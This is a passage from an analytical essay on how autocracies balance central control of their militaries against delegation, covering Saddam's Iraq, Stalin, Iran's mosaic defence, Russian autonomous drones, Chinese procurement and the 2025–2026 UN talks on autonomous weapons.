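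Automation made the members of Parliament more willing to back down, which is puzzling because it did not make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The politicians may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that a frightening new kind of threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either.

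The design also favours the automated threat, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to decide whether to believe Putin. If people's reactions scaled with their belief, a claim they thought had a one-in-four chance of being true would raise their estimate of the likelihood of a launch by about three points instead of 12. The drop might be smaller if the politicians were reacting to uncertainty, because a possible bluff adds to that uncertainty.

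A vague hint may achieve little, as one real exchange shows. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Trump of the Dead Hand during an online quarrel. Trump responded by announcing he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions".

### Why distrust of officers might help a bluff

Leaders hate to give up control over a nuclear launch, which is the most obvious reason to doubt a claim that the decision has been automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest in passing that people may be readier to believe the claim when it comes from an autocracy known not to trust its military. They don't develop the point, but one possible reason is that such a government has more to gain from automation. Putin might worry that his officers would refuse an order likely to bring American missiles down on their families, so a foreign government may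 find it plausible that he has replaced them with a computer. A British prime minister would gain little by doing the same, having already trusted submarine commanders with a sealed letter.

This is the argument for trusting machines over soldiers, seen from the enemy's side. When a ruler fears his army, purges and signs of divided command give foreign governments reason to think someone might disobey his launch order, which weakens an ordinary nuclear threat. But they also make it more believable that he has taken the decision away from the people who might disobey.

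However, an automated threat requires that neither Putin nor his officers be able to stop the launch, and the argument supports only removing the officers, which the command missiles already largely do. Distrust of his officers gives Putin no reason to give up his own power to call off a launch. A ruler who won't let a general move a regiment without permission seems especially unlikely to build a weapon that ignores his own order to stop. A British government would therefore have reason to reconsider if it had been counting on Russian officers to disobey, but not if it had been counting on Putin to back down.

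## Does central control survive the pressure of war?

A ruler may never have to decide on a nuclear launch, but his army must make thousands of decisions a day in a conventional war. If he insists on approving each one, he may lose. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) argues that how tightly a dictator controls his army depends on which threat he fears most. Regimes that don't fear coups and have ambitious aims abroad adopt practices more common in democracies. Since threats change, a ruler can tighten or loosen control during a war, and he can treat two parts of his army differently.

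### Saddam Hussein lets go, for a while

Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 is the most striking example. Saddam Hussein's Baath Party seized power in 1968 with the help of army officers, then removed them within two weeks. According to one of his generals, Saddam compared the army to a pet tiger. By 1980 the party's militia, the Popular Army, had 250,000 members, more than the regular army.

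Talmadge's dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), uses recordings and documents from Saddam's government to show how he ran the Iran-Iraq War. After he invaded Iran in September 1980, nearly all battlefield decisions went to him or to a small circle in Baghdad. Commanders were afraid to act without permission from headquarters or their political officer. Many hid their defeats because reporting one could lead to execution, and as a result they didn't get reinforcements. Senior officers later said they often learned what was happening at the front from the news media before they heard it from their own commanders.

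Saddam also ordered that troops could retreat only if the enemy outnumbered them by set ratios, and a Punishment Corps behind the lines later enforced this. The formula replaced his officers' judgment long before software could have done so, and a colonel whose position was hopeless for some other reason had to stay.

By mid-1982, Iran had recovered most of its territory and invaded Iraq. Saddam reportedly had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance. He also began promoting officers who had fought well, whether or not they belonged to the party. But the big changes came only after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986. In meetings that July and the following March, his generals apparently convinced him that Iraq could not win by defending fixed positions, and that he could not direct an offensive lasting several weeks from his palace.

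Saddam gave the new freedom mainly to the Republican Guard, which grew from two brigades to more than two dozen. He let its commanders run their own battles and talk to the other services, stopped moving them from post to post, and recalled many political officers from the army. In the first half of 1988, Iraq regained nearly all the land it had lost in the previous five years, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in August.

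He protected himself while he did this. As the Guard went off to fight, he formed a Special Republican Guard, mostly from the old Guard's members, to defend him in Baghdad. He kept the Guard, the militia and the regular army under separate chains of command. As soon as the war ended, he removed much of the Guard's wartime leadership. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, links this return to old habits to Iraq's poor performance in 1991 and 2003.

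The theory does not easily explain the timing of Saddam's main reforms, since Iran had been a grave threat for four years before he made them. Talmadge answers that rulers respond to the threats they perceive, and that Saddam did not decide until 1986 that Iran endangered him more than his domestic enemies did. The recordings partly support this. But if we had to infer a ruler's fears from how he treated his officers, no case could disprove the theory.

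The CIA's *Iraq's Wartime Government* (June 1986) suggests another motive for Saddam to loosen his grip. It says the length and cost of the war had forced him to share power with his senior colleagues, partly to shore up his support and partly to spread responsibility for war policy. Political weakness may explain why he consulted more people in Baghdad, but it is a less convincing reason for him to trust a brigade commander.

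It's also unclear how far down the new freedom went. The military historian Kenneth Pollack, whom Talmadge cites, stresses that the Guard's training and offensives were heavily scripted, though he accepts that generals tried to encourage initiative. The Guard rehearsed on full-size copies of Iranian positions. Its generals could plan the attack, but a captain probably had to follow the plan he had rehearsed.

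Iran's leaders fought the same war and never relaxed their control. Under the slogan "Revolution Before Victory", they kept restricting communication and promoting officers for political and religious loyalty, even in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which they trusted more than the regular army. War gives a dictator a reason to delegate, but other fears may matter more to him.

### Stalin's commissars

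Stalin first responded to the German invasion of June 1941 by tightening control. He had abolished joint command by officers and commissars in August 1940, after the Red Army's poor performance against Finland, but he restored it less than four weeks after the invasion. Whole armies were collapsing, he suspected treason, and he had the commander of the Western Front shot. He abolished joint command again in October 1942.

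The foreign threat was enormous on both dates, so its size can't explain why he did opposite things. The war itself may have given him information. After 15 months he had seen which generals kept fighting when they could have surrendered, and he had less need of a commissar to watch them.

Like Saddam, Stalin kept other forms of control. In July 1942 he ordered armies to place detachments behind unreliable units to stop them from retreating, and the secret police stayed in the army throughout the war. A Soviet general in 1943 had more freedom to decide how to fight for a town, but he still couldn't decide that the town wasn't worth the casualties.

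### Iran gives authority away in advance

Saddam and Stalin could adjust their control during their wars because they were alive and in touch with their generals. Iran prepared for a war in which its leader might be dead or unable to reach his generals.

Iran's new rulers created the Revolutionary Guards after the 1979 revolution because they distrusted the army they had inherited from the Shah. As DW explains, part of the Guards' job was to prevent a coup. Despite this concern about coups, according to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026), the Guards' commander divided them in September 2008 into 31 provincial corps, each of which could carry out operations in its area without permission from Tehran. Iranian officials call this "mosaic defence". An American analyst warned that it could lead to unintended escalation, especially in the Persian Gulf.

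Regime security was one reason for the doctrine. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards for the US-based group United Against Nuclear Iran, told Reuters that the Guards developed it after watching Iraq's forces collapse in 2003. They wanted each province to be able to resist an invader and keep enforcing the regime's rule at home. So although a ruler who expects a coup doesn't want any colonel to be able to act alone, one who expects an uprising while the capital is being bombed may want every provincial commander to be able to.

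American and Israeli strikes tested Iran's central control on 28 February 2026 by killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the commander of the Guards. The Guards had already delegated authority far down the ranks, and commanders had named successors three ranks down. The next day the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, boasted in a post quoted by The Soufan Center (2026) that mosaic defence "enables us to decide when—and how—war will end".

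Stopping turned out to be difficult. On the day of that post, Araghchi told Al Jazeera that attacks on Oman, which had mediated between Iran and the United States, were "not our choice". In the transcript in Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), he described the units as "independent and somehow isolated" and said they were following general instructions given in advance. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* reported that within days Turkey had intercepted an Iranian missile and Azerbaijan had accused Iran of sending drones to attack an airport. Iran's military chief denied both attacks.

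On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours. He said the interim leadership council had decided the day before that Iranian forces should stop attacking them unless an attack on Iran came from their territory. In *Iran's President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks*, Harisi (2026) counted dozens of attacks on Gulf states after that decision, including three attempts to hit a Saudi oilfield.

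Isolated units may not fully explain the strikes on the Gulf states. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* points out that Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones towards the United Arab Emirates on the first day, which doesn't look like the work of commanders acting on their own. Instructions issued before the war could have produced such a salvo, but in that case attacking the Gulf states was Iranian policy, and Araghchi was partly making excuses.

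The attacks may also have continued because the order didn't reach the units, or because the Guards ignored a council they didn't respect. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the regime, cited anonymous sources who described serious disagreements over the attacks between Pezeshkian and the Guards' new commander, Ahmad Vahidi. By late April, Reuters' *Iran's Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader's Role* (2026) described Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, as mostly endorsing his generals' decisions. Vahidi, rather than Mojtaba, was the pivotal figure on the night a ceasefire was announced. In August, *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (Keath and Rising, 2026) still found serious differences within the regime over the country's future.

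Mosaic defence helped the regime survive but weakened the ruler's control. The force that the clerics had created to prevent a coup gained much of the power that a coup would have given it.

In this case authority passed to people rather than machines. But a provincial commander who has lost contact with Tehran, like a drone that has lost its link, goes on following instructions that may be out of date. The commander can at least notice that circumstances have changed, but this ability did not protect Oman.

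### Russian soldiers improvise a command system

Vladimir Putin can still reach his generals, but the pace of the fighting in Ukraine, where drones do most of the shooting, puts pressure on Russian central control. CSIS reports that Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, the deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, says unmanned aircraft carry out up to 80% of fire missions. His branch has an interest in reporting a high number, but drones are clearly central to the war.

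Russia's defence ministry had put a unified command system for tactical units into production by 2018, but in the field the data links were unreliable and jamming disrupted them. Soldiers improvised, marking targets in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, and streaming drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. In early 2025 a doctored copy of AlpineQuest began secretly collecting its users' locations. Russian authorities had banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it.

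Volunteers and civilian engineers wrote better tools than the ministry had. The most important is Glaz/Groza, whose developer remains unknown. A drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz, which runs on the drone's controller, works out the target's coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, where Groza calculates how to aim the gun. An officer passes the result to the gun crew. The operator then marks where the first shell landed, and Groza corrects the aim. CSIS reports that Glaz/Groza cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes.

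Humans still make the decisions at every stage of this process, but they are now a drone team and an artillery battery a few kilometres apart, who no longer need to send information up through headquarters and wait for it to come back. Talmadge expects a ruler who fears coups to discourage this kind of direct contact between units. Yet Glaz/Groza reached units for trials in early 2024, less than a year after the Wagner mutiny, and the army now teaches it in its academies. Russia's leaders seem to have wanted faster artillery more than they feared letting officers talk to one another directly.

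The ministry has tried to recover some control by keeping better records. In mid-2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered a database of the losses that drones inflict. It links video of each strike to the operator's personal number, which makes it harder to invent successes, and the footage also helps to train AI. CSIS's account relies partly on a ministry video that was probably propaganda, but the approach makes sense for a principal who can't approve every action in advance but can check afterwards what his agents did. Such checks may deter an operator from lying about a strike, but they come too late to stop him from hitting the wrong building.

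### What jamming does to the operator

Most drones need a radio link so that the operator can see through the camera and steer. A jammer drowns out that link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Distance favours the defender, because in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, a drone 10 kilometres from the operator and 500 metres from the jammer is 20 times closer to the jammer, so the jammer's signal reaches it 400 times as strong. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, when the operator most needs it.

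Satellite navigation is even more fragile. Analysts Justin Bronk and Jack Watling, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*, explain that the signals are very weak when they arrive, so an enemy can easily jam them or send false ones that mislead the drone about its position.

An army can respond to jamming by building a link that is harder to break. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite service on 1 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes the Russians looking for substitutes and using mesh networks, in which signals hop from one radio to the next. Jamming creates demand for autonomy, but all of these links let an army keep the operator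 in charge instead.

The other response is to let the drone finish the attack without the link. In the more modest version, it only attacks a target that the operator has already chosen from a recent picture. In the more radical version, it searches for a target itself, and perhaps nobody sees that target before the strike.

### Which Russian drones choose their own targets?

Software that locks on to a chosen target is now common. A Ukrainian study, Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), states as fact that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with the operator. It attributes the stronger claim, that some of them search for and select targets, to Ukrainian intelligence.

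The best evidence for the stronger claim concerns the V2U. CSIS judges that this drone is probably fully autonomous because Ukrainians who examined captured ones found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but not the parts an operator would need to control them. The drones have flown through heavily jammed areas, and in groups that apparently stay together by recognising markings on one another. But Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that an operator can also fly the V2U over a mobile-phone network. Both accounts may be right, since the Russians have changed the design over time and may have built versions with and without a link.

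Nobody outside Russia knows how many V2Us it uses. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered ones, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). If Ishtuganov is right about the 300 targets a day and the 80% share, drones of all kinds hit about 240 a day. Even if 50 V2Us had all hit targets, they would have accounted for only about a fifth of those hits, and the true share was surely much smaller because many drones miss. CSIS describes Russia's drone forces as a whole as still relying on human control, with limited autonomy.

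Beskrestnov says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that Russia began using AI in 2026 in new versions of another drone, the Molniya, as well as in the V2U. He says V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, and that a user can tell such a drone to fly in a certain direction and look for the first warehouse. The user then knows what kind of building the drone will attack, but not which one or who is inside.

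*How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) reports that on 6 July a drone with no connection to its operator chose a target in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a commercial Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with its recognition software unencrypted and still readable. This is better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure or an intelligence summary, because the investigators could read what the drone was set to look for. But it still comes from one of the warring sides, and the software can't show what orders the launching unit had.

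The evidence is less consistent for long-range weapons. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, as finding and striking targets on its own. But Beskrestnov said it was only "a question of time" before the Shahed family of long-range drones, which includes the Geran, used AI to identify targets. Frontliner may be describing what the weapon can do, while Beskrestnov may be describing how he has seen Russia use it.

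The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued in 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator's guidance, for example to identify a target. That was a reasonable description of most drones at the time, but it no longer holds as a general rule, given the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia attack.

Civilian deaths haven't persuaded Russia to stop. Calibre Defence explains that software can recognise a howitzer fairly easily because little else looks like one, but both armies now travel to the front largely in civilian vehicles. A drone will have great difficulty telling a van full of soldiers from a plumber's van. Such mistakes carry little political risk for Putin.

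The unencrypted software is a more interesting clue about regime security. A ruler worried that someone might turn autonomous weapons against him would presumably start by locking their software, and whoever built the Zaporizhzhia drone doesn't seem to have done even that. One wreck is weak evidence, and Moscow may protect weapons based near the capital more carefully. But together with the army's acceptance of artillery software from an anonymous author, it suggests that fear of a coup has had little influence on how Russia builds its weapons for the front.

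Ukraine is moving in the same direction. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes a race between both sides. Ukraine is a democracy facing the same jamming, and it also wants drones that can finish an attack on their own, so Russia's political system isn't needed to explain why Russia wants them.

### What China buys and puts on parade

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have to judge its military by its equipment. At the Victory Day parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul interpret the display as a message about the kind of force China intends to build. The parade shows that autonomy matters to the PLA's image of itself, but not whether software or soldiers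 choose the targets.

The PLA's procurement requests are more informative because they describe what the buyer wants a system to do. The three researchers found requests for robotic dogs, drone swarms that can identify and track an enemy and coordinate attacks, and software to find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Many had short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting with technology that already exists.

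A request doesn't guarantee that the PLA will receive a system or determine the rules for using it. If a unit asks for a swarm that can find and attack missile launchers, a contractor could supply drones that need human approval to attack, that attack unless a human supervisor stops them, or that attack without human oversight.

China's current weapons vary widely in autonomy. The Lieber Institute finds that the armed drones China exports are mainly remotely piloted, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting. The GJ-11, a stealth drone meant to accompany piloted aircraft, has reached operational testing and is supposed to have much more autonomy in navigation, electronic warfare and attack. China publishes little about how it reviews such weapons.

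The V2U shows that a drone's hardware can be better evidence of the rules for its use. If a drone has no receiver, its operator cannot veto an attack, whatever commanders order. Similarly, a Chinese contract that required every drone in a swarm to accept a recall signal would be better evidence than a list of objects the drones' cameras could recognise. But even that contract would show only what the PLA could do. The PLA might require approval for every attack in peacetime and let the swarm continue alone once an enemy started jamming. Saddam's army followed very different rules in 1987 than in 1980, and the PLA's peacetime rules may be an equally poor guide to its conduct in the second month of a war over Taiwan.

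### How far the retreat goes

Russia has already given machines control over more than the last seconds of an attack. When a V2U drone searches for a target, it selects what to attack, and the search can last for much of the flight. People still decide where to send the drones and what kinds of target they should look for, and there is no sign that Russia has let machines decide where to attack or whether to stop the war.

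This division between people and machines could mean that Putin insists on keeping the large decisions for himself. But Russia's software for recognising targets is far more mature than its software for advising headquarters, so an army that automated whatever worked would have divided the work the same way.

Iran's retreat from central control was wider. In the first week of the war, its political leaders could not reliably stop attacks on countries they said they didn't want to fight. An isolated commander with a long-range missile took more of the decision about whom to fight away from them than a drone choosing between two trucks would have. How much control leaders lose depends mainly on what a weapon can reach and whom its use can provoke, and much less on whether a person or a program aims it.

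A ruler may still find it easier to take authority back from machines than from people. Generals who win battles become heroes, and Saddam dismissed his successful generals as soon as he could. Stalin sent Georgy Zhukov, his most famous marshal, to a provincial command in 1946. A drone that wins battles has no admirers among the officers, and a ruler can put it in storage after the war. If he has to give up control over individual attacks to win, he may feel safer giving it to software than to ambitious captains.

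## What do China's and Russia's positions on autonomous weapons rules show?

A treaty on autonomous weapons could make it harder for a government to loosen its control over them in the middle of a war. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. China and Russia have both said at these meetings that humans must control lethal weapons. If regime security gives them a special reason to want that, it might show in the rules they propose or reject.

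### China's five criteria

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

- It carries a payload that can kill.
- No human intervenes in its task or controls it from start to finish.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
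- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

China proposes a legal ban on weapons that meet all five criteria. The wording allows more criteria to be added, which could narrow the ban further.

China's ban would not cover a drone that searches an area and picks its own targets while an operator watches and can recall it. Such a drone meets only one of the ban's five criteria, lethality. The operator can intervene and stop it, it looks for particular kinds of target, and its software doesn't change in flight. The version of Russia's V2U drone that apparently has no link to an operator comes closer to meeting the criteria, as does an old-fashioned landmine with no timer to disarm it.

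| Criterion | Drone that an operator can recall | V2U without a link | Old landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No | Yes |
| Learns beyond human expectations | No | No | No |

Even landmines fall outside China's threshold for autonomous weapons, because they don't learn. Landmines have their own CCW protocol, so China isn't proposing to leave them unregulated. The Lieber Institute finds that the threshold excludes many of the systems China is developing, and that China kept it unchanged through the 2025 talks.

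Probably no government would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because its army couldn't stop it, predict it or trust it near its own troops. China would therefore lose nothing by giving up such a weapon, and an elected government would give it up just as readily.

China's standard for acceptable weapons is much more demanding. These weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Read literally, that excludes a V2U without a link, as well as the radar-seeking missiles that Michael Horowitz described to Schneider, which find and destroy an enemy radar with no human supervision after launch. Many air forces, including China's, have used such missiles for decades. A V2U without a link is therefore neither unacceptable nor acceptable under China's definitions, and China has no third category.

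The part of China's position that best fits regime security is the requirement that people can suspend a weapon at any time. A ruler who can halt any weapon keeps control over it, even if software chooses every target. But China proposes a legal ban only for weapons that meet all five of its criteria. For weapons it considers acceptable, countries would "decide on their own specific measures". If China's leaders wanted international law to ban all weapons that nobody can recall, they could have made that criterion, the third, sufficient by itself.

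China favours a narrow ban partly because the technology also has civilian uses, so it expects broader talks to produce more disagreements and make any result harder to reach. It also argues that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence. Its model is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which probably succeeded in part because few armies depended on those weapons. If the main military powers would ignore a broad ban, a narrow one that every country signs may be worth more.

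The case for China's good faith is weaker on timing. China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", which according to the Lieber Institute means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. China's own definition is one of the points in dispute, so China can help keep those conditions from being met for as long as it likes. A working paper that China (2025) submitted in November gives more space to landmine clearance than to autonomous weapons. In it, China calls the CCW the most appropriate forum and hopes for substantive progress "as soon as possible", but doesn't mention a binding treaty.

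### "Human primacy" and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 11 March 2026, Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, called for "human primacy" in military uses of AI and said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. He warned against letting AI influence decisions about war too much and against giving algorithms power over life and death. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) notes that he was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and that the US military had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran.

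The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic centred on the demand for unrestricted use. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Horowitz told Schneider that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been trying to get Anthropic to develop autonomous weapons, and that the company was worried about a possible future request. Anthropic did not reject such weapons in principle, but it thought its language models were not yet good enough for them.

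China therefore gave up very little with Jiang's statement. He was criticising a rival over a dispute that was already embarrassing that rival, and he announced no new limit on the PLA. In the same month, a Chinese state-owned company demonstrated Atlas, the system in which one operator directs up to 96 drones. The demonstration is consistent with the statement because, if the operator can suspend the swarm, it is under human control in China's sense, even if he never sees a target before a drone hits it. PLA Daily's insistence on the commander's final authority also leaves room for such a system.

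### Control by "means other than direct control"

Russia accepts that humans should control weapons, but resists almost any attempt to define what that control means. In a paper for the UN on military AI, Russia calls human control "an important constraint" and says that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene to change how a weapon operates or deactivate it. But it also says that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, which can include "means other than direct control". Russia lists greater reliability first among these means.

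Reliability is desirable in a weapon, but it doesn't give anyone control after launch. A missile may work exactly as designed and still be impossible to call back when a school bus stops beside the target.

The phrase "upper-level control system" might mean a headquarters that can switch off weapons its own soldiers have launched, which would suit a ruler who distrusts those soldiers. Or it might mean a computer that supervises other computers, in which case a weapon could meet Russia's standard even if no human could intervene.

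A V2U without a link fails even this loose standard, because neither its operator nor a headquarters can deactivate it. But Russia may not regard the V2U as an autonomous weapon, since it is a loitering munition and a working definition from Russia's defence ministry, quoted by Nadibaidze, covers only unmanned equipment "that is not a munition". Like China's criteria, this definition leaves out the weapon that best illustrates the problem.

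According to the Lieber Institute, Russia holds the commander or official who assigns a mission and orders its execution responsible under the law of war. That person can be responsible even for what a weapon does after he can no longer control it. For example, if an officer sends a V2U drone to find the first warehouse in a certain direction and it kills a night watchman, Russia can identify the officer responsible, even though he could have done nothing to save the watchman once the drone was in the air.

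Russia has also argued that future autonomous weapons could avoid some of the mistakes human operators make, and in 2021 its diplomats gave a presentation at the UN on the advantages of machine vision and AI. It has warned against "hasty decisions" that might hold back technological progress. Some senior officials in Moscow have sounded more cautious. Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of Russia's Security Council, called for regulation of military AI in 2019, and in 2021 his colleague Dmitry Medvedev urged restrictions on some uses of AI. Even so, Russia has kept opposing new international rules on autonomous weapons.

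### The 2025 vote and the 2026 conference

On 6 November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution urging states to finish the elements of a possible agreement before the CCW's review conference a year later. The Lieber Institute reports that 156 states voted in favour, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The resolution was not binding and no state could veto it, so the votes show how each government wanted to be seen as well as what it wanted to happen.

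Russia delayed the CCW conference in Geneva on its first day, 16 November 2026, with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how their idea shrank during the week. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account of other people's motives needs some caution. But his record of the successive drafts is informative:

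1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted it within a year.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand.
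4. At around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised that the instrument would be binding.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected this was a bargaining tactic, but Russian diplomats may have needed Moscow's permission to accept the word "negotiate".

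The change of verb made little legal difference. The earlier draft already required consensus, so Russia could have joined the negotiations and vetoed whatever they produced. But negotiations create an expectation of an agreement to sign, and Russia apparently didn't want even that much pressure. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

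China's role in the talks is unclear. ABC News and Løvold identify Russia and the United States as the main obstacles, and the Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents of binding rules. None of the three sources mentions China. Because the decision required consensus, China must have let the final text pass. It might have accepted a stronger text too, or it might have wanted to delay a treaty and let Russia object so that it could avoid the blame.

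### The United States, and whether regime type matters

The US position is close to Russia's. According to Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026) ("Russia, the US and Israel opposed a ban on 'killer robots'"), Russia, the US and Israel all considered demands for new limits premature and excessive. Løvold describes American and Russian diplomats weakening the text together, as they had weakened an expert group's report in September.

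The Pentagon also has a public policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version of the directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a human to approve each attack. The president ordered a revision in June 2026, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

Horowitz points out that the directive mainly governs how the Pentagon develops and fields these weapons. Separate guidance, based on the law of war, governs a commander's decision to use force. In his view, that law already requires human responsibility whether a soldier uses a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. This is the best argument against a new treaty, and Russia makes a version of it. But it works only if a government follows the law. When Schneider questioned whether the present Pentagon does, Horowitz answered that this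 would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons.

China, Russia and the United States officially want similar controls. China wants people to be able to suspend a weapon, and Russia wants an operator or a higher-level system to be able to deactivate it. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the 2023 directive incorporates, call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. None of the three is willing to let other countries decide whether its weapons meet the standard.

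The 2025 vote also suggests that regime type is a poor guide to a country's position. By the usual counts, roughly half of the world's countries are autocracies, but only 37 of the UN's 193 members did not vote for the resolution, including at least one democracy, the United States. More than 50 autocracies must therefore have voted in favour.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Halfway through the conference, the group put the number of supporters at 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The two figures may differ because many countries had not yet spoken or sent a delegation. Such counts are hard to apply to a country like China, which supports a treaty in principle but keeps postponing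 it.

Military power seems to predict opposition to a treaty better than whether a country is a democracy. The United States, Russia and Israel all build advanced weapons, expect to use them, and have recently fought wars. The seven countries that proposed negotiations are all democracies, but none is a leading developer of autonomous weapons, so they would give up less under a treaty. With so few major military powers to compare, nobody can separate the effect of democracy from the effect of having military capabilities to give up.

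Regime type may matter more inside a country than at the UN, because a democracy has more people who can force a disagreement into public view. Anthropic could publicly refuse the Pentagon's terms, and Senator Gallego could publicly ask the defense secretary how he would protect commanders' judgment. A Chinese company or legislator that challenged the PLA publicly would take a much greater risk. The Lieber Institute also notes that other major powers, such as China, share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

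### Control, freedom of action or reputation?

China's and Russia's positions could have at least three explanations. Their leaders may really want control over their weapons. They may want freedom to develop and use whatever turns out to work. Or they may want to look responsible, especially beside the United States. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | China | Russia |
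|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in control | A demand for weapons that people can stop, even when this costs something in battle | The demand exists on paper; practice is unknown | The demand exists on paper, but Russia apparently uses drones that nobody can stop |
| Freedom of action | Narrow definitions, national discretion and talks in which each state has a veto | Fits well | Fits well |
| Reputation | Support in principle, criticism of rivals and reluctance to block a popular proposal alone | Fits well | Fits badly |

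A wish to keep their freedom of action best explains China's and Russia's positions. Both governments define autonomous weapons so narrowly that rules would cover few useful ones, and both want the talks to stay in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where they have a veto. Russia has called moving the talks elsewhere "counterproductive". The same motive also explains the behaviour of the United States, which a fear of coups or a wish to please the treaty's supporters cannot explain.

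Reputation also helps explain China's position. Abstaining on the 2025 resolution left China as free to act as a vote against it would have, without grouping it with Russia and the United States, which both voted no. Jiang's statement and Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden on nuclear weapons also let China appear responsible without changing any weapon it is known to have. Russia, by contrast, was still objecting after two o'clock on Saturday morning with most of the conference against it, which suggests it cared less about approval.

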